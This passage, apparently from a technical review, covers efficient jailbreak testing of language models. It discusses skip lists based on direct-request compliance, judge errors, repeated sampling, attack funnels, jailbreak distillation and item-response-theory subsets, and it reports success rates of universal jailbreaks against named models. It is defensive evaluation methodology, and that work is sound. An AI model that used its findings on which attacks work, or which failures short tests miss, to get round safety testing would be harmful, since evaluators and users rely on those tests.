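The argument from the maximum depends on the judge reducing each answer to success or failure, as judges usually do. Suppose a direct request draws a response that scores 0.625 from the demanding judge in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, which is enough to pass. The tester counts the behaviour as permitted and skips the attack. That attack might have raised the highest score to the maximum of 1.0, even though the highest success was already 1 and could not rise.

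Under the rules that Maple and colleagues apply, two violations can differ even more. Their judge rates most responses on two scales from 0 to 2, one for how far the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how far it helps someone carry it out. For most categories of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. A model might excuse fraud in answer to a plain question without explaining how to commit it, then give instructions in a roleplay. Both responses would be violations, so a tester who stopped after the plain question would have recorded the right verdict but missed the more dangerous answer.

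Only measurements of how harmful answers are, with and without attacks, can show how often this happens. Some techniques may well make answers worse, and skipping those would lose little information. Until a tester has those measurements, a more cautious rule is to skip a behaviour only if the direct response already has the highest possible score. An attack then can't improve on the direct request in either success or score. The rule still depends on how well the scale measures harm, since a response can be specific and convincing and still contain instructions that don't work. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the severity of harm separately from compliance.

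### What a report has to disclose

In the example with the encoding, readers need four counts to work out all three success rates: 100 behaviours in the original set, 30 permitted on direct request, 70 attacked and 21 broken. They can't recover the other two rates from "30%" alone. With several techniques, the tester should publish the result for each combination of technique and behaviour and mark skipped combinations as skipped. Recording them as zeros would count permitted behaviours as successful refusals, and readers couldn't tell unexplained blanks from tests that crashed.

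Averages also depend on whether plain requests are included. Nguyen and colleagues found a mean success rate of 26.8% across eight attacks and three models, as scored by the demanding judge. When they included the plain requests as a ninth row, the mean fell to 24.7%. The difference is small here because the plain requests are only one row in nine, but a reader comparing either figure with another study's has to know whether it includes them.

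Nguyen and colleagues also ask for *matched baselines*. If an attack gets five attempts at each request, the tester should send the plain request five times as well as once. Otherwise, part of the attack's apparent gain may come from the extra attempts, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeating plain requests can rival sophisticated attacks. The number of attempts also affects which behaviours get onto a skip list, so the report should state how many plain requests the tester sent and how many had to succeed.

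For a cascade, the report should give the order of the techniques and the number of prompts that entered and left each stage. Readers can then calculate how many successes each technique added and the total, but they can't work out how a late technique would have done on the whole set.

Testers need to decide on these records before the run. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a comparison afterwards unless they kept detailed logs. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because existing logs weren't enough. In the published jailbreak studies they reviewed, they often found that the definition of the success rate was ambiguous and that the accompanying code didn't include its calculation.

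Disclosure cannot provide the results of attacks that nobody ran, but a tester can estimate them by running all the techniques on a random sample of the permitted behaviours. In the example, testing six of the 30 behaviours this way would take 600 more responses and reduce the saving from 25% to 19%. Six behaviours are too few to estimate any one technique's success rate precisely, but they could reveal an encoding that the model usually fails to decode.

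## How well a few direct requests show what a model permits

In the examples so far, the tester knew which behaviours the model permitted. Real testers have to infer this from a few responses scored by a judge. The model may respond differently if the request is repeated, and it may refuse a closely related request that the tester counts as the same behaviour. Several research groups have run controlled experiments on repeated requests, but there is less evidence on related ones.

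### Sending the same request again

How much a model's responses vary depends partly on its *temperature*, a setting that controls how often it picks a word other than the most likely one. At temperature 0, it should always pick the most likely word. At higher temperatures, the choice also depends on a number called the *random seed*.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plain harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18.4% and 27.7% of requests got more than one label across their 20 responses.

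Some of these requests changed label only between refusal and partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests that changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting them as compliance instead lowered it to 17.8%.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the verdicts steadier, but some still change. Across five seeds, an average of 7.8% of requests changed label at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at 1.0. The responses at temperature 0 should have been identical, but Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of the requests. Larsen suspects that tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors are the cause. The deployed product may also run at a different temperature from the test. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends testing safety at every generation setting available to the user.

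Within each model, requests with more compliance had less consistent labels (rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70), which is worrying for a skip list. This is partly arithmetic. The models refused most of the time, so most requests had no compliance and perfect stability, and a few compliant responses to any of them would lower its stability. Whatever the cause, many permissions were less consistent than most refusals. The models complied at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. Larsen calculated that a user would need a median of two attempts to get the first compliant response in these cases, which implies that the model typically complied only about half the time.

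Larsen also asked how many responses a tester needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the majority label of all 20 for 92.5% of requests, three matched it for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. But 83.1% of this model's responses were refusals, so labelling every request "refused" without sending any would also match the majority most of the time. Overall agreement therefore doesn't show how often the "permitted" labels are right, which a skip list depends on.

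Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, come closer to measuring how well a few direct requests show what a model permits. They sent 5,694 requests from AIRBench, a benchmark based on policies and regulations, to two small models. Each model gave five responses per request in one run and 150 in a separate run. A response counted as unsafe if it contained harmful material or failed to disengage from a harmful task.

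| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses in the run of 5 | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses in the run of 150 | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Requests with at least one unsafe response in 5 | 771 | 84 |
| Requests with at least one unsafe response in 150 | 1,554 | 290 |
| Requests flagged in the run of 5 but never in the run of 150 | 7 | 8 |

Five responses per request were enough to estimate how often each model produced something unsafe, but too few to identify many of the requests that could draw an unsafe response. The longer run found twice as many of these requests for Qwen and more than three times as many for Gemma.

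The same figures show that the models permitted many of these requests only occasionally. If 0.63% of Gemma's responses were unsafe and all of them came from 290 of the 5,694 requests, then those requests drew an unsafe response about 12% of the time on average. For Qwen, the average is about 28%. A tester who skipped all of these requests would leave out attacks on many that the models usually handled safely.

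The last row of the table covers requests that produced a failure in the short run but none in 150 further attempts. These made up eight of Gemma's 84 short-run failures (9.5%) and under 1% of Qwen's. Gemma may have complied by a rare chance in the short run, or the judge may have made a mistake. Both figures understate how unreliable short-run failures are, because a single unsafe response in 150 attempts was enough to count as confirmation.

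Chouldechova and colleagues found out why an average can stay still while the number of obtainable requests grows. They sent the 100 requests in a set called MaliciousInstruct to two Llama 2 chat models, sampling 49 responses at each of 49 combinations of temperature and related settings. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly all of them. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. Small chances add up quickly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

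1 − (1 − p)^K

so a request that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 49 attempts with probability 0.39.

In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 usage-policy questions discussed earlier to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. They used temperature 2.0, twice the highest setting Larsen used. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the questions, whereas the questions' creators had reported 31% for the same model with one response per question. Both figures include some harmless questions.

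Nguyen and colleagues repeated 50 plain requests 100 times each at temperature 0.8. Their model, Llama 2 7B, had complied with none of them when it gave one response per request. With 100 responses, the phrase list counted at least one as compliant for every request, a trained classifier did so for 80% of requests, and the demanding judge for 50%. One of the researchers read responses informally and estimated the share at about 42%. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Nguyen and colleagues do not establish how many of the rest show real compliance that safety training had only made rare, and how many are poor responses that the judge wrongly accepted.

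### Ten requests to larger models

All of these experiments used small models, several of them old. The research organisation FAR.AI tested much stronger ones in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 360 requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about cyberattacks. Before applying any jailbreak, they sent each request ten times to each model, to imitate someone who naively repeats a question until the model answers. They counted a model as complying with a request if it complied at least once in the ten attempts.

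Half of the requests came from the DeepHarm set and ask for specific technical information without stating a harmful purpose. The other half came from the Propensity set and are less technical and plainly harmful. No model complied with any Propensity request. The table gives the number of DeepHarm requests each model complied with, out of 36 in each domain.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber | All 180 requests |
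|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 | **15** |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Even under this lenient rule, the models complied in 17 of 1,440 combinations of model and request, or 1.2%, so a skip list would save almost no work when testing for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The rates for hate speech or copyright infringement could be much higher, because developers have put less effort into guarding against most other harms.

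Timm and colleagues describe no step that removed the compliant requests before the attacks, and their final stage still used all 72 requests in each domain. Keeping them in made little difference, because an attack had to work on at least 75% of a domain's requests (54 of 72) to count as a "universal" jailbreak there. In Grok 4.5's most permissive domain, even if all seven compliant requests counted as successes, an attack would still have had to work on 47 of the other 65.

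Many of the refusals came from developers' filters, which can reject a request before the model generates anything. Claude Fable 5's filter blocked every direct request in all five domains. In biology, the filters of the other three systems blocked between 80.6% and 100% of requests. Blocking also varied between repeats, so a request blocked once could get through later. If a tester records these results as the model's observed policy, the record mostly describes the filter. It would be better to record blocked requests separately from the model's own refusals, because a technique that gets past the filter may reach a model that has never been tested on that request.

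### Mistakes by the judge

The tester sees only what the judge reports. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between a true rate of compliance p and the rate that a judge will report on average:

reported rate = t × p + e × (1 − p)

where t is the share of compliant responses that the judge recognises and e is the share of other responses that it wrongly reports as compliant. They describe two systems that both comply half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because its mistakes fall differently, the judge reports 46% compliance for one system and 60% for the other. Knowing a judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to correct its verdicts.

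Two judges can also agree on most labels but often disagree about which responses are compliant. Larsen had two judge models label about 35,000 responses from two of the models, and the judges chose the same label for 89.1% of them. Most of this agreement was about refusals. Claude 3.5 Haiku marked 2,915 responses as compliant, but Llama 3.1 70B agreed on only 1,417 of those (48.6%). Llama labelled 940 of the rest as refusals.

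The choice of judge can determine which behaviours testers skip. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Vicuna-7B, the phrase list counted 15 responses as successes, the demanding judge 12 and the trained classifier two.

FAR.AI used three judges and passed a response only if all three did. One rated compliance, one rated relevance to the request, and one checked how much of the expected harmful content the response contained. For comparison, human annotators labelled 600 responses to jailbreak attempts. The combined judges wrongly passed 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Reviewers then re-examined the 84 responses on which the judges and annotators disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and changed the human label on 18.

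The 2.3% false-success rate can't be right for plain refusals. At that rate, ten responses from a model that always refuses would include at least one false success 21% of the time. Outside biology, Gemini 3.1 Pro's filter blocked hardly any of the 288 direct requests, so the judges should have reported about 60 false cases of compliance. They reported only one case of compliance, true or false. Plain refusals are presumably easier to recognise than the confused or evasive responses that jailbreaks often draw. A tester who wants to know how far to trust a skip list should therefore measure the judge's errors on responses to direct requests, rather than use an error rate measured on responses to attacks.

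Broadwater and Broadwater's check bears more directly on false "permitted" verdicts, because their study used no attacks. One of them read 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with 81.1% of its "unsafe" labels, so nearly one in five of those labels was wrong by that reader's standard.

Sampling more responses only helps if the judge's mistakes are random, and some aren't. Larsen compared the labels that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave to identical responses and found that they differed for 0.44% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% from Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge this consistent will usually repeat a mistake whenever the model repeats a response. If a model always answers a question about malware with the same harmless lecture, and the judge misclassifies the lecture as instructions, ten responses will produce ten false reports of compliance. A person would catch the mistake by reading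 one of the responses.

### How many responses should count as permission

Once the judge has scored several responses, the tester needs a rule for combining the scores into one verdict. The table below gives the probability of a "permitted" verdict under four rules, depending on how often the judge reports compliance. It assumes the responses are independent.

| Share of responses reported as compliant | Any of 2 | Any of 10 | At least 3 of 5 | All 5 of 5 |
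|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.001 | below 0.0001 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.0003 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.96 | above 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.998 | above 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.77 |

The 5% row could describe either a model that complies one time in 20 or a model that never complies but is scored by a judge that wrongly reports compliance 5% of the time. Under the "any of 10" rule, the model that never complies gets a "permitted" verdict with probability 0.40, and sending more requests raises that probability.

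The independence assumption is not quite true. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) also treats repeated responses as independent, but warns that conditions on the provider's servers may make them resemble each other. Ten similar responses contain less information than ten independent ones, so the real differences between the rules may be smaller than the table shows.

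Red Hat's tool uses "any of 2" to decide when to stop testing a prompt, and FAR.AI uses "any of 10" to measure a baseline. FAR.AI's rule suits its purpose because a persistent user needs only one success. It would be a poor rule for a skip list, where wrongly judging a behaviour to be permitted would mean skipping its adversarial tests.

In an ordinary test, a false report of compliance affects one result among many, but when the tester is building a skip list, it removes every attack on that behaviour. In the earlier example of 20 techniques with five generations each, a tester who wrongly concludes that the model permits a behaviour tries none of the 20 techniques on it, and no later result in the run can expose the error. The operator may then release a product with a weakness that the skipped attacks would have found. Wrongly concluding that the model refuses the behaviour is less serious,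 because it only adds 100 unneeded responses to the run and wastes some money.

These mistakes also add up when a model refuses most behaviours. Suppose a model always permits 10 out of 100 behaviours and always refuses the other 90, and the judge wrongly reports compliance for 5% of refusals. With "any of 10", the tester would put about 36 refused behaviours on the skip list alongside the 10 permitted ones, so more than three quarters of the list would be wrong. With "at least 3 of 5", the expected number of wrong entries is 0.1. But even that rule is unreliable with a very poor judge. Maple and colleagues' judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses, and at that rate "at least 3 of 5" would label a behaviour the model always refuses as permitted 28% of the time.

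Requiring compliance on every request can miss behaviours the model permits, because the judge scoring the responses makes mistakes. If a judge overlooks 23.6% of compliant responses, as FAR.AI's judge did with responses to attacks, a model that always complies will be scored as compliant on all five of five requests only 26% of the time. It will meet a threshold of at least three of five 91% of the time. Since a miss only leads to some unnecessary attacks, the stricter rule may still be worth using for the most dangerous behaviours.

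A tester can use different rules for reporting a behaviour and for skipping its adversarial tests. One compliant answer that a person has confirmed belongs in the report, because it shows that users can obtain the behaviour. It doesn't justify skipping the attacks, because the model may still refuse four times out of five, and attacks can test whether those refusals hold. The tester could skip only the behaviours that the model provides nearly every time, and would then still attack the many requests that drew an unsafe response less than half the time in Broadwater and Broadwater's tests.

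### From one request to a whole category

Repeating a request shows only how consistently a model permits that request. Skip lists usually name broader categories, such as "hate speech" or "malware", so the tester has to assume that the model treats other requests in the category the same way.

FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 show that a model can comply with some requests in a domain and consistently refuse others. The model complied with 15 of 180 DeepHarm requests and none of the 180 Propensity requests, although both sets cover the same five domains. In the radiological and nuclear domain, it complied with 7 of 36 DeepHarm requests and refused the other 29 in all ten attempts, along with all 36 Propensity requests. A tester who saw the seven and put the whole domain on a skip list would omit adversarial tests for 65 requests that the model had refused every time. The inheritance rules in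 garak's typology could produce the same kind of error automatically.

The two sets differ in more than one way, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the different results. DeepHarm's technical wording and unstated purpose could each make a model less likely to refuse, and the sets also came from different writing processes.

A tester can't avoid the problem by asking the model which requests are harmful. Timm and colleagues asked this separately and counted a blocked question as a "harmful" rating. By this measure, Grok 4.5 rated all 36 radiological and nuclear DeepHarm requests as harmful, including the seven it had complied with.

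Harm categories also differ in how consistently repeated responses to the same request get the same label. Larsen sorted the 876 requests into categories by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. All 15 self-harm requests were stable, while 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests and about 22% of the hacking requests were unstable. A single verdict might therefore represent self-harm fairly well and copyright very badly. The keyword sorting is crude and 15 requests are few, so these figures are a reason for caution but not a reliable guide to which categories a tester can trust.

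Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether similarity between requests predicts failure. They used a statistical model to rank the requests that had produced no unsafe response in five attempts, based on each request's wording and the results of the short run. Then they checked the ranking against the run of 150. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 40.8% of the top tenth produced an unsafe response, compared with 16.0% of all the requests that had passed the short run. For Gemma 3n E4B, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%. A much simpler ranking, based on how close each request was in meaning to the five nearest requests that had failed, did almost as well.

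A request is more likely to succeed if similar ones do, but similarity predicts success only weakly. Even in Qwen's top tenth, 59% of requests produced nothing unsafe in 150 attempts. Broadwater and Broadwater did not use requests with the same intent to predict each other, so predictions within one narrow behaviour may be better. Their method is meant to find requests that deserve more testing, and using similarity to decide which requests need no attacks would require much stronger predictions.

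A model's system prompt can affect whether it complies more than the request itself does. Broadwater and Broadwater sent 313 forbidden requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT to Qwen 2.5 7B, 25 times each. Without a safety instruction in the system prompt, 57 requests produced at least one unsafe response. With a short instruction to help with harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones, only six did. If a tester made a skip list from the model without the instruction and used it on a chat application with the instruction, the application would have refused at least 51 of the 57 listed requests in all 25 attempts. Testers therefore need to send the direct requests to the same configuration as the attacks.

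Changing the language can have a similar effect. Vicuna-7B stopped complying with most of the requests it had permitted once they were translated. A model that permits a behaviour in English may therefore not permit it for users who write in Zulu.

A model's answers to chat requests may not show what it will do when asked to act. FAR.AI tested models through ordinary chat requests, without giving them tools or letting them work through a task in steps. A model that explains how an intrusion works might still refuse to carry one out, or it might carry one out but refuse to explain it. Until a tester has tried both, they have no good reason to treat explaining and acting as a single entry on a list of behaviours to skip.

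### Whether attacks make the answers more harmful

A model that complies with a direct request may still give a less harmful answer than it would under an adversarial attack. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* gives the example of requests for hate speech, which models sometimes fulfilled without producing toxic language.

But attacks can also make answers less useful, a loss researchers call the *jailbreak tax*. If it were large and universal, a direct answer would usually be the most useful one an attacker could get, and testers would miss little by skipping the attacks. Timm and colleagues report that earlier work found such a loss, but that in newer research it disappears as models become more capable. They didn't measure how accurate the answers in their own tests were or how much they would help an attacker, so their results don't settle how answers obtained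 through attacks compare with direct ones.

If the newer research is right, skipping the adversarial test is riskiest when a strong model gives a guarded answer to the direct request. An attack would lower the quality of the answer only slightly and might remove the model's reservations. Guarded answers are common in some models. In Larsen's tests, 14.4% of Gemma 3 12B's responses were partial answers and 7.1% were full compliance. If a tester counted both as permission, the model would have held something back in about two thirds of the responses counted.

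Current judges may not be accurate enough for the cautious rule of skipping tests only for behaviours whose direct answers already get the top score. Broadwater and Broadwater's judge agreed with the human reader on whether a response was safe or unsafe in 80.0% of cases, but on its score on a three-level scale in only 49.0%. Of the 77 responses that the judge placed in the middle, the reader put 57 at the harmful end, 17 at the safe end and three in the middle.

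The comparison is even harder if the judge doesn't assess attacked and direct answers in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues' demanding judge counted DeepInception's layered fiction as successful in 56 of 150 cases, while their trained classifier counted no successes. If a classifier like that scored attacked answers lower than direct ones, the tester couldn't tell whether the fiction had made the answers less harmful or only harder for the classifier to recognise as harmful. Human readers with relevant expertise could compare direct and attacked answers to the same requests without knowing which were which. A few dozen such pairs for each technique would give a tester better grounds for skipping the adversarial tests than the judge's scores alone.

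## Other ways of shortening an adversarial test suite

A skip list shortens a run only if the model permits some of the behaviours being tested. The four models that Timm and colleagues tested complied with only 1.2% of direct requests, so a tester who studies weapons or cyberattacks needs other ways to cut the work. Several methods save far more work than a skip list can, but they also leave out attacks on behaviours that the model refuses, which a correct skip list never does.

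### Fixed cuts

The simplest method is to decide before the run how many requests to send. garak lets a tester lower the cap on prompts per probe, sample fewer generations per prompt or select probes by tier. Lowering the cap from 256 prompts to 64 removes up to three quarters of a probe's requests, although some probes ignore the cap. Reducing the generations per prompt from five to two removes 60% of requests.

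garak's developers don't give a figure for the accuracy that a lower cap costs. The loss depends on how common the failures are. Suppose three of a probe's 256 prompts work on a model. A random 64 of the prompts would include at least one of those three 58% of the time. Fewer generations hide occasional failures in a similar way. If a request draws an unsafe response 12% of the time, the average for the Gemma failures that Broadwater and Broadwater found, five generations reveal the failure 47% of the time and two reveal it 23% of the time.

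Tiers rank probes by importance, with 1 at the top, then 2, 3 and 9. NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, a guide to a testing service that runs garak, puts the grandmother roleplay in tier 1 when it is used to request slurs and in tier 2 when it is used to request Windows keys. Tier 9 contains many old versions of the "DAN" jailbreak, a prompt to play a character without rules, and the probes that use Do-Not-Answer, a collection of questions that models should refuse. Dropping tier 9 therefore removes some of the plainest questions in the tool.

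The service's default configuration makes about 79,070 requests, with three generations per prompt. It does not follow the tiers exactly, since it includes a tier 3 probe for terminal control codes but omits both versions of a tier 1 attack that disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it. NVIDIA does not report the error for the default selection either.

Fixed cuts don't use anything the tester learns about the model during the run. This makes them crude, but every model gets the same test, and a judge's mistake can't remove an attack.

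### Sampling from 100 million attacks

Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 components: 23 ways of embedding a harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona or an appeal to false authority, 17 transformations of the text or its medium, and 6 follow-up messages. They tested 1,500 of the more than 100 million valid combinations. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. Both sets covered the 23 embedding methods about equally.

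Even 1,500 attacks were too many to try on all 360 requests and four models, so the researchers used a funnel.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed to continue or pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 others | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

The funnel was applied separately to each combination of attack, model and domain. The first stage took 240,000 attempts, while the full set would have taken 2.16 million. A combination that fails at the first stage takes 8 attempts instead of 72, or 89% fewer. One that reaches the end takes 104, which is 32 more than without the funnel, so the funnel reduces the total number of attempts as long as more than a third of combinations fail at the first stage.

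The researchers also estimated how much screening would save an attacker who needs a single universal jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of a domain's requests. In their model, confirming a candidate takes 103 attempts. Screening each candidate with eight attempts first would cut the median cost across the five domains from $925 to $164 for Grok 4.5, and from about $3,300 to $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 30 screening attempts per candidate instead of eight, the costs would rise to $323 and $979, respectively.

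The funnel discards few attacks by bad luck. An attack that the judges would score as successful on exactly 75% of requests has only about a 3% chance of failing the first stage. Mistakes by the judges matter more. In the validation sample, they missed 23.6% of real successes. If that rate holds for every attack, a jailbreak must work on about 98% of requests for the judges to score it as successful on 75%. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have produced more jailbreaks than they counted.

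A larger, deliberate omission is that an attack that works on 20 of a domain's 72 requests will usually fail the first stage, even if no other attack works on those 20. The funnel tests whether one attack works across a whole domain, not which behaviours a user can obtain. Red Hat's cascade is the reverse in this respect, because it drops a request once an attack has worked on it.

The two ways of choosing attacks gave very different counts of universal jailbreaks.

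| Model | Random (1,000 attacks) | Expert-guided (500 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

An expert's choice was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok, and 26 times as likely against Gemini. The ten pairings of these two models with the five domains still ranked in nearly the same order by success rate in the expert and random searches (correlation 0.93). A random sample was therefore enough to show where the models were weak, but it greatly understated how easily someone with experience could exploit them.

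If 1,000 random attacks all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the possible attacks work. In a space of 100 million attacks, up to about 300,000 could still work. The space also excludes attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues left for later because of their cost.

### Choosing prompts that worked on other models

A tester can reuse attacks that worked on other models instead of sampling blindly. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) ran existing jailbreak methods against four small "development" models, using 200 target behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark. They counted how many of the four models each resulting prompt broke, and used several rules to select prompts for a fixed test. The compute-heavy search for attacks happens once, and testers run only the selected prompts on each later model.

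The researchers then tried the selections on ten other models. This was a safety test throughout, and the table gives averages for single-message attacks.

| How they selected prompts | Prompts that succeeded | Behaviours with any prompt in the test | Behaviours obtained at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 95% | 66.7% |
| Most development models broken | 81.8% | 77.5% | 66.9% |
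| Best prompts for each behaviour in turn | 73.3% | 100% | 85.4% |
| One best prompt per behaviour, then the most successful | 80.3% | 100% | 81.0% |

The second row shows that a short test can have a much higher success rate without obtaining more behaviours. Choosing the most successful prompts raised the success rate by almost 29 percentage points over random selection, but the test obtained practically the same share of behaviours. It had no prompts for 45 of the 200 behaviours. Taking the best prompts for each behaviour in turn gave a lower success rate but obtained about 37 more behaviours from the average model.

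A prompt that broke none of the four development models would rank at the bottom under every rule except random selection, even if it would break a new model. Skip lists are based on the model under test instead, but they don't identify which of the remaining attacks are worth sending.

### Item response theory

Exam designers have long used *item response theory* to choose questions that reveal the most about a candidate. On language models, an early use was tinyBenchmarks, a 2024 method for shortening capability tests. For a safety test, the theory gives each model a resistance θ and each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability that the model responds safely is

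P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When θ equals b, the chance is 50%. A high a means that the chance changes sharply around that point, so the prompt separates resistant models from weaker ones. Researchers estimate a and b from the responses of many models. The information that a prompt gives about a model's resistance is then

a² × P × (1 − P)

Suppose a tester knows nothing about a new model and starts with θ = 0, the assumed average. The first prompt has a = 2 and b = 0, and the model refuses it. If resistance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable value of θ is now 0.52. The tester has three prompts to choose from.

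| Prompt | a | b | Predicted chance of a safe response | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 51% | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 99.4% | 0.03 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.06 |

A tester using item response theory sends the prompt expected to reveal the most about the model's resistance to attack, updates the estimate of that resistance, and chooses again. The tester leaves out prompts that the model will almost certainly refuse and prompts that separate models poorly. A skip list leaves out only attacks that the tester predicts will succeed. Leaving out predicted refusals as well means that a wrong prediction can hide a failure nobody has seen.

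*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure only on capability tests, after estimating a and b from 102 models. On MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, the procedure used one fiftieth of the questions but predicted how models would rank on a related test better than random sampling did, and its scores fluctuated less during training.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the same method to six safety tests. They repeatedly set aside ten models, estimated the prompt values from the others, and measured the correlation between the short test's ranking of the ten and the full test's, where 1 means an identical order. The table shows how many prompts adaptive selection needed to reach a correlation of 0.90.

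| Test | Full size | Prompts sent | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTest | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 (0.90 not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The method greatly shortens the tests it works on, but on two of the six tests a random sample did as well or better. WMDP and SafetyBench are multiple-choice tests, so they also don't measure whether a model would refuse a request.

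Because a ranking can be right even when the scores behind it are wrong, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured the error in the scores themselves in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. With about ten adaptively chosen prompts, 97% to 99% fewer than in the full tests, they estimated scores on HarmBench and two other benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than with ten random prompts. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% with 25 prompts. With 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

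These savings begin only after the calibration, which took Fonseca Rivera and colleagues about a million responses. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend the approach for benchmarks that testers will use on many models, and the full test for one-off evaluations.

### Why an accurate score can hide a rare failure

Suppose a model refuses all but five of 1,000 dangerous requests. Removing those five from the test changes the model's score by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' fixed 25-prompt test of refusal had a typical error of 0.047 on the same scale, nearly ten times as large as that change. A short test can therefore meet its accuracy target whether or not it contains any of the five requests. A random sample of 25 requests would include at least one of them only 12% of the time.

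Choosing prompts by how well they distinguish between models can make a shortened test more likely to miss a new weakness. A request that nearly every earlier model refused is of little use for ranking models, so the procedure leaves it out. Both research groups removed prompts on which all their models behaved alike. This makes sense for comparing those models, but if a later model were the first to fail on one of the removed prompts, the short test would not detect it.

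The formula also gives each model a single level of resistance, but a model can be strong in general and weak on one subject. Grok 4.5 complied with seven direct requests about radiological and nuclear weapons and none about chemical ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three broad traits to explain 77% of the differences between models on the eight benchmarks. The remaining 23% could include the subject-specific weaknesses that a red team is looking for.

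AIR-Bench's prompts cover 314 risk categories. If each prompt belongs to one category, the six-prompt test leaves at least 308 of them untested. It may still rank ten models well, but an operator would learn almost nothing from it about whether a product will help with fraud.

### Subsets chosen on older models

A prompt's difficulty depends on the models being tested as well as on its wording. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that their estimates describe the particular models they tested. If developers train new models to resist roleplays, roleplay prompts will succeed less often, and those that once separated strong models from weak ones may no longer do so. A subset that was informative last year can then consist mostly of attacks that all new models refuse.

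Both groups tested their methods on held-out models, but chose those models at random rather than by release date. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' collection includes 36 Qwen models, many of them close variants, and they used three quarters of the collection for calibration. A held-out Qwen model would therefore usually have had near relatives among the models used to choose the prompts. A stricter check would be to choose the prompts using models released before a certain date and test them only on later models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their results don't show that the same items will stay informative for future models.

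Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that attacks transfer. They selected prompts using four models, then evaluated them on a set that included larger and newer models, where the average success rate was still high. But a high average doesn't show that the prompts exposed each model's particular weaknesses. To guard against missing some, a tester can add a random sample of the discarded prompts to each run. If the new model fails many of them, the subset is out of date.

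### Sending more tests where attacks succeed

Item response theory favours prompts with uncertain outcomes because its purpose is measurement. A tester who mainly wants to find failures can instead favour attacks that are likely to work. Choosing these attacks while still learning which ones work is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull.

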